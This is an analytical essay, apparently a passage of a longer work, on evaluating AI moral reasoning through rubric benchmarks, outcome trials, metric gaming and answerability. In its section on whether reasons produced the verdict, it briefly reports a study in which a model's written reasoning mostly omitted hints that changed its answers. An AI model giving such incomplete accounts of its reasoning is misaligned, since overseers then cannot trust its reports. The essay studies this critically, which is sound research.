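The explanation scores 7 of 9 points, or 78 out of 100. It gets full credit for the last criterion because it avoids the error.

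The formula printed in the paper gives a different result. It is

score = Σ sgn(p) × r × p / Σ |p|

where p is a criterion's weight, sgn(p) is its sign, and r is 1 or −1 depending on "fulfillment". Multiplying a weight by its own sign makes it positive. If r is 1 whenever the answer does what the criterion describes, the example scores (3 − 2 + 1 − 3) / 9, or −1/9, and it would rise to 5/9 if the explanation made the false claim about hate speech. That can't be what Chiu and colleagues intended. If r is 1 whenever the answer handles the criterion correctly, the example scores 5/9, but on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper's text describes a scale from 0 for the worst possible answer to 100 for the best, and on that scale the same answer gets 7/9.

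The published results fit the 0 to 100 scale. Models' reasoning satisfied roughly 53% of the criteria and scored 55 on average, whereas the average would have been about 10 on the other scale. Zhu and Lazar's description of the scoring rule also matches the 7/9 reading.

In an appendix, Chiu and colleagues explain why they didn't use the formula from HealthBench, a medical benchmark. That formula leaves negative weights out of the denominator and sets any negative total to zero, so an answer that meets no positive criterion scores zero whether or not it also makes harmful errors. Their own rule gives the harmful answer a lower score, but it also gives points to an empty answer, which would score 33 on the Kenyan rubric and about 10 across the whole benchmark, given its mix of weights.

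A more serious weakness is that a grave error lowers the score so little. The paper's sample rubric concerns a Himalayan expedition on which a climber called Alex shows signs of altitude sickness, just as the team has its only chance to collect medical data. The rubric's 20 criteria have weights that add up to 51, ignoring signs. Recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague has a weight of −3, so an answer that made this recommendation but was otherwise perfect would score 94. Another answer might say only that the team should turn back, because Alex is confused, nobody could mount a rescue at that height, and the data are not worth a life. Many climbers would prefer this answer, but it would score between 33 and 45, depending on how generously the grader read it. A benchmark could deal with this by capping the score of any answer that makes one of the gravest errors, instead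 of just subtracting points.

### What the models scored

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 of the scenarios and graded both the final answers and the "thinking traces", the text a model produces before it answers. The figures below are averages over the models, taken from the paper's table of results, where they agree with the individual models' results. The paper's text gives lower averages for some kinds of criteria, including 41.5% for logical process and 77.5% for harmlessness in the traces.

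| | Thinking traces | Final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 55.0 | 72.3 |
| Identifies relevant considerations | 52.7% | 68.9% |
| Reasons clearly | 53.6% | 72.1% |
| Integrates considerations logically | 47.9% | 64.9% |
| Supports a helpful outcome | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Avoids harmful advice | 81.1% | 85.1% |

The high scores for avoiding harm are less impressive than they look. In the Himalayan rubric, both harm-avoidance criteria describe errors, so an empty answer would satisfy them. The low scores for traces are also hard to interpret. Companies that don't release their models' weights usually show only a summary of the model's thinking, and a thin summary will miss many points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36 on its traces and 74 on its final answers. Chiu and colleagues take its traces as a sign that skill in mathematics and programming may not carry over to moral logic, but its final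 answers scored slightly above average for moral logic.

Longer texts have more chances to meet a criterion, so the paper also reports a corrected score, which is the original score multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average length of the model's texts in characters. The correction changes the ranking substantially. In the traces, Qwen3-30B led before correction, but its score fell from 70.3 to 19.0. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from the lower half of the table to first place because its score fell much less, from 50.9 to 40.0.

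This correction for length is too severe. A model whose answers average 5,000 characters can't score above 20 even if every answer is perfect. One whose answers averaged 100 characters could score about 100 without saying anything of substance, because it would get credit for avoiding errors. The correction also penalises companies for displaying more of their models' thinking. Comparing answers of similar length would be fairer.

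Chiu and colleagues used the model GPT-oss-120b as the grader. They compared its yes-or-no decisions with those of an expert philosopher, and it got an F1 score of 0.77, averaged over the two kinds of decision. A second philosopher got 0.75. The model is therefore about as good a grader as the second philosopher, although both disagree with the first fairly often.

As a check on the rubrics, experts wrote essays of about 500 words on 30 scenarios at low, medium and high quality. The three levels received significantly different scores. The high-quality essays averaged 53, and equally careful essays that other experts wrote for the opposite conclusion averaged 55, a difference that could be due to chance. If these figures are on the same scale as the models' scores, the models' final answers scored higher than the high-quality essays by trained philosophers. But the models' answers were also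 longer, at about 4,900 characters compared with roughly 3,000 for an essay.

### Whether the rubrics were too strict

Zhu and Lazar argue that models reason better than earlier scores suggest, mainly by criticizing MoReBench. They say an open-ended answer develops one line of thought and leaves out many relevant points, so an omission doesn't show that the model is unaware of the point. They therefore had models write their own rubrics, which covered most of what the experts' rubrics contained.

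| Model | Human rubric covered by the model's list | Score of the model's open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

This is good evidence that models can list more considerations than they mention in an answer, which is the kind of gap between competence and performance that Chomsky had in mind. But LLaMA 3.2 3B is a very small model, and a measure that puts it within three points of Gemini 2.5 Pro may be too easy to do well on. In a stricter comparison in the same paper, based on similarity of wording, 46.5% of the human points had no close match. Zhu and Lazar warn that such comparisons can miss the same idea in different words, so the true coverage is probably between the results of the two measures.

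The models' lists also contained 2.26 times as many unmatched points as the human ones, partly because GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case and the experts about 23. Many of the extra points were about presentation, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar accept that critics may not count these as moral considerations.

Their strongest objection is to the wording of the human criteria. In one case, a student wants to keep a German shepherd at college. Under the expert's criterion, an answer passes if it "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large, active dog. Under GPT-5.4's own version, it passes if it considers the dog's welfare and whether a dorm suits it. The grader said that GPT-5.4's answer met its own criterion but not the expert's. Across 5,181 such pairs, answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and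 the model's version 89.4%.

MoReBench told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, not points specific to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against this instruction. GPT-5.4 classified 44% as failing and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

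The 44% figure depends heavily on the judge. When three models checked the human criteria for 100 cases, they unanimously failed only 23.8% of the criteria. Still, each found more faults in the human rubrics than in any model's, so the experts probably did break the instruction often. The judges may also give higher marks to criteria that sound like their own.

The higher scores are harder to interpret, because a more general criterion is also easier to meet. One expert wanted an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist with an unclear path forward. The rewritten criterion requires only that the answer address the practical implications of declining medication. After the changes, Gemma 3 4B, another very small model, scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2. Either the small model reasons about these cases almost as well as the large one, or the new rubrics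 no longer separate good reasoning from mediocre. Scoring Chiu and colleagues' essays on the rewritten rubrics could settle this. If the deliberately poor essays also scored close to 90, that would show the rewriting had made the test too easy.

Zhu and Lazar admit that writing a rubric is a different task from arguing for a decision, and that rubrics of this kind can't check for logical fallacies or establish that a recommendation follows from the argument. They also acknowledge that a model that does well on their carefully structured dilemmas might still overlook what matters in a messier situation, as in the experiments by Kilov and colleagues. Without human answers to the same open-ended task, they say, nobody can tell whether a score of 60 is above or below human level. The 30 expert essays are early evidence that it isn't below, but they are too few to prove it.

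### Who chooses the criteria and weights

Rubrics were meant to avoid the need for a single correct verdict, and they largely do. On MoReBench, essays for opposite conclusions got nearly the same score, which couldn't happen on a benchmark that scored only verdicts. People who disagree about whether Meta should have removed the Kenyan comment can agree that a good explanation has to address how people were using the word.

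Experts may not agree on how much each point counts. Suppose one explanation covers current usage but not the history of violence, and another covers the history but not current usage. Neither discusses political debate, and both avoid the error. On the rubric above, they score 67 and 44. If a different expert gave the history a weight of 3 and usage a weight of 1, the scores would be reversed. Both experts would be making a moral judgment about what matters most about ethnic insults near an election, just as a platform does when it decides how bad a wrongful removal is.

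The choice of criteria can also be contentious. In the Himalayan case, an answer gets two points for conceding that pushing on may be more respectful of Maya, the colleague who speaks for Alex and wants to continue. Someone could reasonably think her wishes don't matter once Alex is too confused to judge the danger. An answer gets another two points for identifying Alex as the strongest climber, but the scenario calls Alex the most reliable one, so an accurate answer could miss those points.

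MoReBench asked for criteria that don't depend on any moral theory. It also includes a smaller set of 150 scenarios in which experts wrote the rubric from the standpoint of one named theory. Models' reasoning traces averaged 65.9 on Kantian rubrics and 64.8 on utilitarian ones, but 58.0 on virtue ethics and 56.7 on contractarianism, which derives morality from what self-interested people would agree to. Naming the theory makes it clear which standard the score reflects. It would also let a utilitarian and a Kantian each see how well a model reasons by their own theory, without agreeing on a shared rubric.

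The difficulty extends to defining competence. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT Lab, a research group working on AI and normative theory, observes that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about what models can do. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) tries to avoid relying on human answers by setting structural conditions that any competent reasoner should meet, whatever its values. These conditions could expose a system that contradicts itself, but they would have more trouble detecting one that consistently treated lies as worse on Tuesdays, unless they specified that the day of the week doesn't matter. That is a moral claim, though an easy one to defend.

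A rubric still needs a ground truth, but for the criteria and weights rather than the verdict. This is progress, because people agree more about what is relevant than about what to do, and anyone who objects to a score can point to the line of the rubric they reject. To make use of this, evaluators would have to publish the rubrics with the scores and show how much the ranking changes under other reasonable weights.

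### Whether the reasons produced the verdict

A rubric assesses the stated reasons, but moral competence depends on what actually led to the decision. Kierans and colleagues highlight a finding from Snoswell and colleagues' survey that studies assessing models' justifications seldom check whether the reasoning supports the decision. Even when it does, the model may have produced the justification after making the decision.

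To test whether models' thinking affects their choices, Chiu and colleagues replaced it with the experts' essays. Models changed their choice 81 to 92% of the time when the essay argued for the other option, compared with 1 to 10% when it argued for the option they had already chosen. They conclude that the written thinking is probably faithful, meaning it reflects what determines the answer.

The experiment shows that text in that position can determine the answer, but not that the model's own thinking mentions everything that influenced it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the right answer to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time. The high switching rate is also worrying, because a system that adopts whichever conclusion seems well argued is easy to mislead.

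People don't always explain their own reasons accurately either. In a 1970s experiment, shoppers choosing among identical pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, then explained their choice by the quality of the fabric. It would be unfair to demand complete explanations from a model when no person can give them. But a model's explanations are easier to check, because it can go through the same case hundreds of times with small changes and no memory of the earlier rounds, which no person can do.

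Suppose a model removes a comment, and its stated reason is that the comment demeans Kikuyu people. Testers can rewrite the comment to mock the followers of every party, keep the word "tugeges", and give the new version to the model. If the model leaves it up, the stated reason probably played a part in the first decision. If the model removes the new version too, but leaves both versions up without the word, the decision depended on the word. A grader who saw only the original comment and the model's explanation could still have given the explanation full marks.

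## Measuring what a decision does to the people affected

A system can reach a sensible verdict for good reasons and still leave people worse off, because acting on the verdict changes what happens to them. Benchmarks rarely capture these effects, because their labels stay the same whatever anyone does with the system's answers. Measuring the effects requires following people after the decision and comparing them with similar people who got a different one.

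### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

Hospitals use models to predict how patients will fare, and often choose them for their accuracy. But van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients and still predict well. Their example is a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to cut back because of the side effects. It builds a model of six-month survival from its past records and decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now withholding radiotherapy from the people it helps.

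Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. The model predicts that those with slow-growing tumours will be alive after six months and that the others won't. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the slow-growing group but saves 20 people in the fast-growing group.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months, slow-growing | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
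| Alive after six months, fast-growing | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| All survivors | 120 | 100 |
| Accuracy of the model | 60% | 70% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The model's scores go up when twenty more people die. AUC, a standard measure in medicine, is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting half. It rises because the patients the model predicted would die now die more often.

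Checking the model's calibration would reveal that something had changed. If the model predicted a 50% chance of survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 30% now survive, its probabilities are wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to outcomes. But the usual remedy for a model that has drifted is to update it. The updated model would correctly predict a 30% chance for these patients, and the update would remove the evidence of harm.

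A model's score can also fall when its use helps people. Suppose a model flags 100 people as being at high risk of a heart attack and another 100 as low-risk. Without treatment, 30 people in the high-risk group and 10 in the low-risk group would have one. Treating the high-risk group cuts its heart attacks from 30 to 15. The AUC then falls from 0.66 to 0.56, and a hospital that tracked only this figure might abandon a model that had helped prevent 15 heart attacks.

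The proof covers a simple setting in which the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model sorts patients into two groups. Real cases are messier and need not involve software. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, reviewed 1,431 people who had died in hospital after doctors restarted their hearts. About 60% died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected severe brain damage, and the rest died of failing organs or another arrest. Three or four experts studied each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 64% of cases at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more, and in 16% all of them did. A 1% chance is a low bar, and in 69% of cases every expert put the chance below 5%. Nobody can check these estimates because the patients are dead,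 and records of such deaths make a poor prognosis look accurate whether or not it was.

Evidence from patients whose doctors continued treatment is somewhat reassuring. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 people in Germany who were still in a coma after three days and stayed on life support for at least four weeks. None of those with two or more bad test results within 14 days had a good outcome a year later, so a careful combination of tests probably does detect hopeless cases rather than just reflect doctors' pessimism. But only 33 patients had a good outcome, so the tests could still be wrong about several in every hundred patients who would have one.

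### The case against deciding by predictive accuracy

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a more general argument in *Against Predictive Optimization*. Their target is any system that uses machine learning to predict what a person will do or what will happen to them, and then bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They studied eight such systems, including COMPAS, a hiring tool and a tool that flags children at risk of mistreatment, and raised the same seven objections to each:

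- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because of a planned move to another city, and tutoring won't change that. The decision can also alter the outcome, as when high bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.
- The model predicts something measurable that stands in for what people care about, such as arrests for crimes or sales for good work.
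- The people in the training data differ from the people the system judges. Courts use one pre-trial tool in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so it overstates the danger.
- Lives are hard to predict. A formula with two facts about a defendant does about as well as COMPAS with 137.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups.
- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions would use up much of the money the system saves.
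- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. Critics currently have to prove harm, but they want everyone to presume such a system illegitimate until its developer answers the objections. In the published version (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), they make the more modest claim that such systems "fail on [their] own terms".

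This argument doesn't apply to most content moderation, because a classifier trained on annotators' labels imitates their judgments of posts and doesn't predict anyone's future. It would apply to a platform that suspended accounts it expected to break the rules next month.

One reply is that human decisions have most of the same faults. A judge who sets bail is also guessing what a defendant will do, has learned from arrests but not from undetected crimes, and can make reoffending more likely by setting bail too high. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, biased and often arbitrary, and that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They suggest alternatives such as simple published rules or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

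Better predictions can also reduce harm. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors estimated that if New York judges had released defendants according to an algorithm's ranking of risk, missed court dates could have fallen by up to 25% without jailing more people, or the number jailed could have fallen by up to 42% without more missed dates. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (2016) finds that in business decisions such as pricing, predictions of demand can lead to good results even when companies don't properly work out how their own prices affect it.

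These replies weaken the presumption of illegitimacy, particularly since Wang and colleagues picked their eight systems for being consequential and had only partial evidence for many of the objections. But the bail study defends the algorithm by estimating how many people would be in jail and how many would miss court, rather than by reporting its accuracy. This defense concedes the main point, which is that accuracy is a reason to expect a benefit but someone still has to check that the benefit occurs.

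### Counting cancers that screening missed

The best check is usually a randomised trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a model to some caregivers, chosen at random, and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. A recent Swedish trial of breast cancer screening randomised the patients instead, assigning 105,934 women either to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read every scan, or to screening where AI determined whether a scan needed one reader or two and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

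Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and false alarms were equally rare. The trial's main outcome was the number of cancers that appeared between screenings, which are the ones women would most want screening to catch. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer with AI. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

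The two results are less alike than they seem. The detection rate is a form of recall, with the cancers that appeared between screenings as the misses, so the published figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. AI helped find about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. The extra cancers raise the detection rate whether or not finding them helps the women. Some would probably have turned up at the next screening, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused any trouble, and finding those exposes women to needless treatment.

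The trial also contains a moral judgment. Because AI-supported screening saves radiologists' time, the trial's designers wanted to show only that it was not much worse than screening without it, and they set the limit at 20% more cancers between screenings. The result met that standard. Whether 20% was the right limit depends on how many delayed diagnoses are worth accepting to save a given amount of work.

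### What hiding posts does to readers and targets

Experiments like this are rare in content moderation. The two largest were on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users each (Grüning and Katsaros (2026), *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*). The first hid comments only after another user had reported them. Many people had already read them by then, so views of offensive comments fell by just 12%. The second used Perspective API to score every post as it was posted, and hid posts with a toxicity score of 0.70 or more from the newsfeeds of half the users.

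Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but the researchers found no significant effect on how often people visited, how much they posted, or how many offensive posts they wrote themselves. There were enough users to detect even very small effects. The tool that hid the posts also decided which ones counted as offensive, so the 95% figure shows that the filter worked as designed, not that people saw 95% fewer posts that would have offended them. The researchers did not ask users how they felt.

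A smaller experiment did measure users' mental health. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) had 664 people install a browser extension for Facebook, X and Reddit, which hid toxic posts from some of them for six weeks. Surprisingly, that group's symptoms of anxiety and depression got worse by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of randomly chosen content had no such effect. Those who had toxic posts hidden also became lonelier, and the harm was greater for people who saw more posts from ordinary users than from celebrities and organisations. The researchers think the filter cut people off from what their friends were arguing about.

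This was a careful experiment, but the extension hid anything with a toxicity score above 0.33, less than half of Nextdoor's threshold. It must have removed a lot of ordinary bickering as well as abuse, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of removing only the worst posts. An overlapping team's earlier experiment, reported in Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues' *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, also differs from the Nextdoor trials. When an extension hid toxic content, people spent less time on the platforms and their own posts were less toxic.

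These studies all followed readers, but the people with most at stake are often those the posts attack. The economist Rafael Jiménez Durán found in a Twitter experiment that reporting hateful tweets made their targets more active, while the people who posted them carried on as before. Marginal Revolution's *The economics of Twitter moderation* (2022) quotes the findings. Activity is a weak measure of how targets are doing, since someone may post more because they feel safer or because they are defending themselves.

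The most important evidence on how moderation affects the people targeted by hate comes from Germany, which began fining platforms that failed to remove hateful posts. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, estimate that the law reduced anti-refugee hate crimes by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media. Attitudes towards refugees didn't change, which suggests that the law worked partly by making it harder for attackers to coordinate. The effect is small, and the study was not a randomised experiment. But a refugee who avoids an assault because of the law may not have a social media account, so a platform's data about its users could miss the benefit.

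### Whether a complete outcome measure would be an ethical metric

Hiding hateful posts could therefore make some readers lonelier and some refugees safer. Consequentialists, who hold that the right action is the one with the best consequences, would add up the effects on everyone. If a single number could express how good the consequences were, that number would be an ethical metric. On this view, a system that always achieved the highest possible value would always act rightly, regardless of what its annotators thought or how badly it explained itself. This is the most fundamental argument for reducing ethics to a metric, because it offers an account of what makes the right answer right.

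Parts of such a measure already exist. Health economists use quality-adjusted life years, which count a year of illness as a fraction of a year in full health. The mental health experiment used this method to estimate the cost of hiding toxic posts at about $158 per person. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that people who care about both accuracy and fairness have good reason to value an algorithm by a weighted sum of the two.

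Anyone building the full measure would have to decide what counts as a benefit. The $158 figure values lost quality of life at each participant's own income, so the same anxiety has a lower dollar value when a poor person has it. The experiment also found that people thought less well of themselves, relative to others, when they saw less bad behaviour. Letting other users feel superior is a doubtful reason for a platform to leave abuse up. Even people who agree that only consequences matter can disagree about which ones to count. The economist John Harsanyi, for example, was a committed utilitarian but wanted to exclude preferences based on malice or envy.

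Distribution is easier to deal with. Suppose that leaving up a set of insulting posts gives 1,000 readers one unit of enjoyment each and harms ten targets by 90 units each. The total is 1,000 − 900 = 100, so the posts should stay. If harm to the worst-off people counts 1.2 times as much, the total is 1,000 − 1,080 = −80, and they should go. A consequentialist can use either formula, and we can't use data to choose between them, just as we can't use it to choose the weights on errors.

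Rights are harder to include in a measure. Suppose a government will suppress five lawful posts unless a platform takes down a sixth, equally lawful one. Taking it down scores better if the measure counts suppressed posts. Someone who believes in a right to free expression may answer that the sixth author has a claim against the platform, even if violating it would help the other authors. The measure could count the platform's own violations as worse than the government's, but then the same outcome would get different scores depending on who brought it about, and the score would no longer depend only on how good the outcome was.

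Some goods may have no common scale. The philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a test for this. Suppose a careful person compares a policy that protects sharp political satire with one that protects people from ethnic insults, and finds neither better. If the two were equally good, a slight improvement to the first, such as one fewer wrongful removal a year, would make it better. If the person still finds neither better, the policies were not equal, and no single number for each can represent how they compare. However, the person might only be unsure which is better. A measure could also give ranges instead of single numbers, but the ranges would not always show which policy to choose.

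The last difficulty is that nobody observes most of a decision's consequences. A trial can show how a group did on average with and without a treatment, but not how a particular patient would have done if doctors had continued life support. Effects on public debate or ethnic relations may take decades and have many other causes. Consequentialists reply that people can only act on expected consequences, and that an imperfect estimate is better than none. That is reasonable, but any metric in use still measures only a small part of what consequentialists think matters.

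A consequentialist could accept all this and compare the ideal measure to a thermometer. Scientists needed a lot of physical theory to design good thermometers, but anyone can now read one without knowing the theory. Similarly, building the measure would require ethical judgment, but using it would not. This seems right in principle if consequentialism is true and the goods involved can be put on one scale. But both claims are heavily disputed in moral philosophy, and anyone who builds the measure takes a side on them. Even then, the measure would capture moral performance rather than moral competence, although a long record of good outcomes is better evidence of competence than a single success, because luck averages out.

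### When people start aiming at the number

A measure that works well can stop working once people try to raise it. Wang and colleagues give the usual wording of this principle, known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They mention an American proposal to give donated kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life from them. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get a transplant, and the proposal failed partly because this would have penalised people for looking after their kidneys.

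In 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", which it measured largely by counting interactions such as comments and reshares. This was a sensible measure, because a comment from a friend is often a sign of a worthwhile exchange. But outrage also produces comments, so interactions could get worse and still be counted as meaningful. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, European political parties told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards more negative messages. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative.

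Facebook had reason to expect this. Grüning and Katsaros cite a 2018 note in which Mark Zuckerberg observed that engagement tends to rise as a post gets closer to breaking the rules, even when people say afterwards that they dislike it. Rizzi and Stalinski (2025) likewise warn in *Toxic Content and Engagement* against taking engagement with toxic posts as a sign that users are satisfied or better off.

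The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different problem, which he calls value capture. A person or group starts with rich and subtle values, encounters a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to use that version instead. Nguyen's examples include American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, such as a focus on public service or research. Afterward, many simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school that would take them. They had adopted the ranking's definition of a good school instead of working out their own, which is different from gaming the ranking.

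Rankings help applicants who don't know any lawyers, and they can show that a school's reputation is undeserved. They become a problem when people stop asking whether the rankings reflect what they care about. Under Goodhart's law, people keep their original values, so they can notice that the measure has gone wrong, as Facebook's own researchers did. Value capture makes the failure harder to notice. If a moderation team comes to define fair moderation as 99% accuracy, it will see the removal of the Kenyan comment as part of the acceptable 1% of errors, or even as correct, and have no reason to ask what "tugeges" meant.

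## Who answers for a judgment

Even if the removal of the Kenyan comment counts as an acceptable error in Meta's statistics, the user still wants someone to explain the removal and lift the strike. Whether anyone has to do so depends on who is responsible, and "responsible" has at least four meanings. Causal responsibility means having brought something about. Liability means owing compensation or facing a penalty, usually under the law. Blameworthiness means deserving criticism for a fault. Answerability means having to justify a decision when asked and correct it if it was wrong.

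In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver caused the death but doesn't deserve blame. Liability depends on the law, since under strict liability a court can make people pay however careful they were. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the driver is also answerable, because drivers have a duty to guard against this kind of harm. The child's parents may demand an account of what happened, and it would be disrespectful for the driver to dismiss it as bad luck. The account can be short, perhaps only that the driver took care and something uncontrollable went wrong.

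Other philosophers of answerability, such as David Shoemaker, think people answer only for what reflects their judgment, and this driver never chose to hit anyone. Kiener replies with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who doesn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

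Kiener's view suits content moderation. Meta had some grounds for listing "tugeges" in January 2024, and perhaps nobody was at fault when the software acted on the list a year later. But Meta caused the removal, and a platform that removes posts has a duty to guard against removing acceptable ones. The user could therefore demand an answer without first proving negligence. Kiener adds that answering for something doesn't require a detailed explanation of how it happened, so a company can't avoid answering for a removal by saying its model is a black box.

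### Two systems that make the same decisions

Suppose Systems E and F moderate the same 10,000 posts and make the same decision on every one, including 250 wrongful removals. They also send authors the same explanations, word for word. E has a named office that must give reasons when an author asks, listen to objections, restore posts and remove strikes. With F, authors who write back get no reply, because no one at the company has the job of reading their messages.

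E and F produce the same outputs, so they get the same score on every metric computed from those outputs. Better labels, different weights for errors or a stricter rubric for the explanations would change both scores equally.

A defender of metrics can point out that the systems won't stay equal. E's office will restore some posts and learn from complaints which rules are going wrong, so E may make fewer mistakes next year. A study that followed the authors would detect the difference. This is a good practical reason to have the office, but on this argument answerability matters only as a way to improve other numbers.

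To see whether answerability matters for its own sake, suppose neither system makes mistakes. An author whose post broke the rules can ask E's office why the post was removed, argue, and lose. Under F, the author has nobody to ask. Someone who thinks only consequences matter will see little difference beyond the author's frustration, but someone who thinks people with power over others owe them a justification will say that the company running F wrongs the author, even though the decision was correct. The example can't settle that dispute, but it shows that no metric of outputs alone can detect whether anyone is answerable.

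### Judgment as commitment

One could still say that E and F judge equally well and that the office is a separate matter. Some critics of AI reject this because they think judging includes taking responsibility for the result.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1966 program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, distinguished deciding from choosing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In his view, deciding is calculation, so a programmer can automate it, while choosing takes judgment. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked what judges know that people couldn't tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought this was the wrong question. He wrote that computers might reach correct verdicts, but on grounds that no human being should accept, and that people ought not to give them such tasks.

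Weizenbaum's claim about grounds is too sweeping. A system that keeps a comment up because the comment mocks blindly loyal voters rather than Kikuyu people relies on grounds that most people would accept. Weizenbaum makes a better point about large military computer systems, which many people had built up over years and nobody fully understood. He wrote that such systems in effect have no authors, so there is nobody to ask whether what they do is right.

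The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith makes a similar distinction between reckoning and judgment in Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*. Reckoning is manipulating representations, which Smith thinks is all that any AI does so far. Judgment requires commitment to the world that the representations are about. If his coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he would assume that someone had jostled the desk or that there had been an earthquake, because cups don't leap by themselves. A system with judgment must also have something at stake and must "give a damn", a phrase Smith takes from the philosopher John Haugeland.

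The coffee cup example no longer separates people from machines so clearly. When an AI agent tests a program it has written and gets an impossible result, it will often look for a mistake in the test. Caring is harder to check for. Having a stake can also make judgment worse, which is why judges are expected to withdraw from cases they have an interest in. Smith presumably means a stake in getting the answer right. But a moderator can care a great deal about the truth and still have no power to change a slur list. The Kenyan user needs someone who has that power and will get into trouble for ignoring a justified complaint.

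In *Words Without Consequence*, an essay for The Atlantic, Roy (2026) applies the idea of stakes to speech. Penalties and loss of reputation give people a reason to be careful about what they say. But in a passage that MIT News quotes, Roy writes that these pressures depend on "a continuous agent whose future can be made worse by what they say", and he thinks a language model is no such agent. Dizikes (2026) reports in *Q&A* that Roy wants someone to be answerable for every piece of text in public life, such as the comments people send to lawmakers about a proposed policy. This would still allow many uses of AI. Roy's own centre at MIT, for example, uses it to find themes in public discussions, and participants can check and override the results at each key step.

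### Whether a machine can give testimony

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, turn the idea of standing behind one's words into an argument about when anyone should believe a machine. They build on the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of what it means to assert something. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To assert something is to take on a commitment to defend it with reasons and to act accordingly.
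2. Only someone whom others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment.
3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible.
4. So a machine can't assert anything, and its outputs aren't testimony.
5. Its outputs can therefore justify a belief or an action only if a person vouches for them.

Brandom illustrates the first step with a two-year-old who says the house is on fire. The child doesn't grab a favourite toy and run, and doesn't understand that the words call for leaving, so the child hasn't really claimed that there is a fire.

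Sparrow and Flenady support the third step by arguing that holding someone responsible makes sense only if that person could feel remorse or suffer punishment, and that people recognise such feelings in one another's faces and bodies. This argument seems to exclude too much, because people often hold companies such as Meta responsible, and a company has no face. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that Meta consists of people who have faces. They also say the wider argument needs only the conclusion that machines aren't moral agents, which most writers on the subject accept for various reasons.

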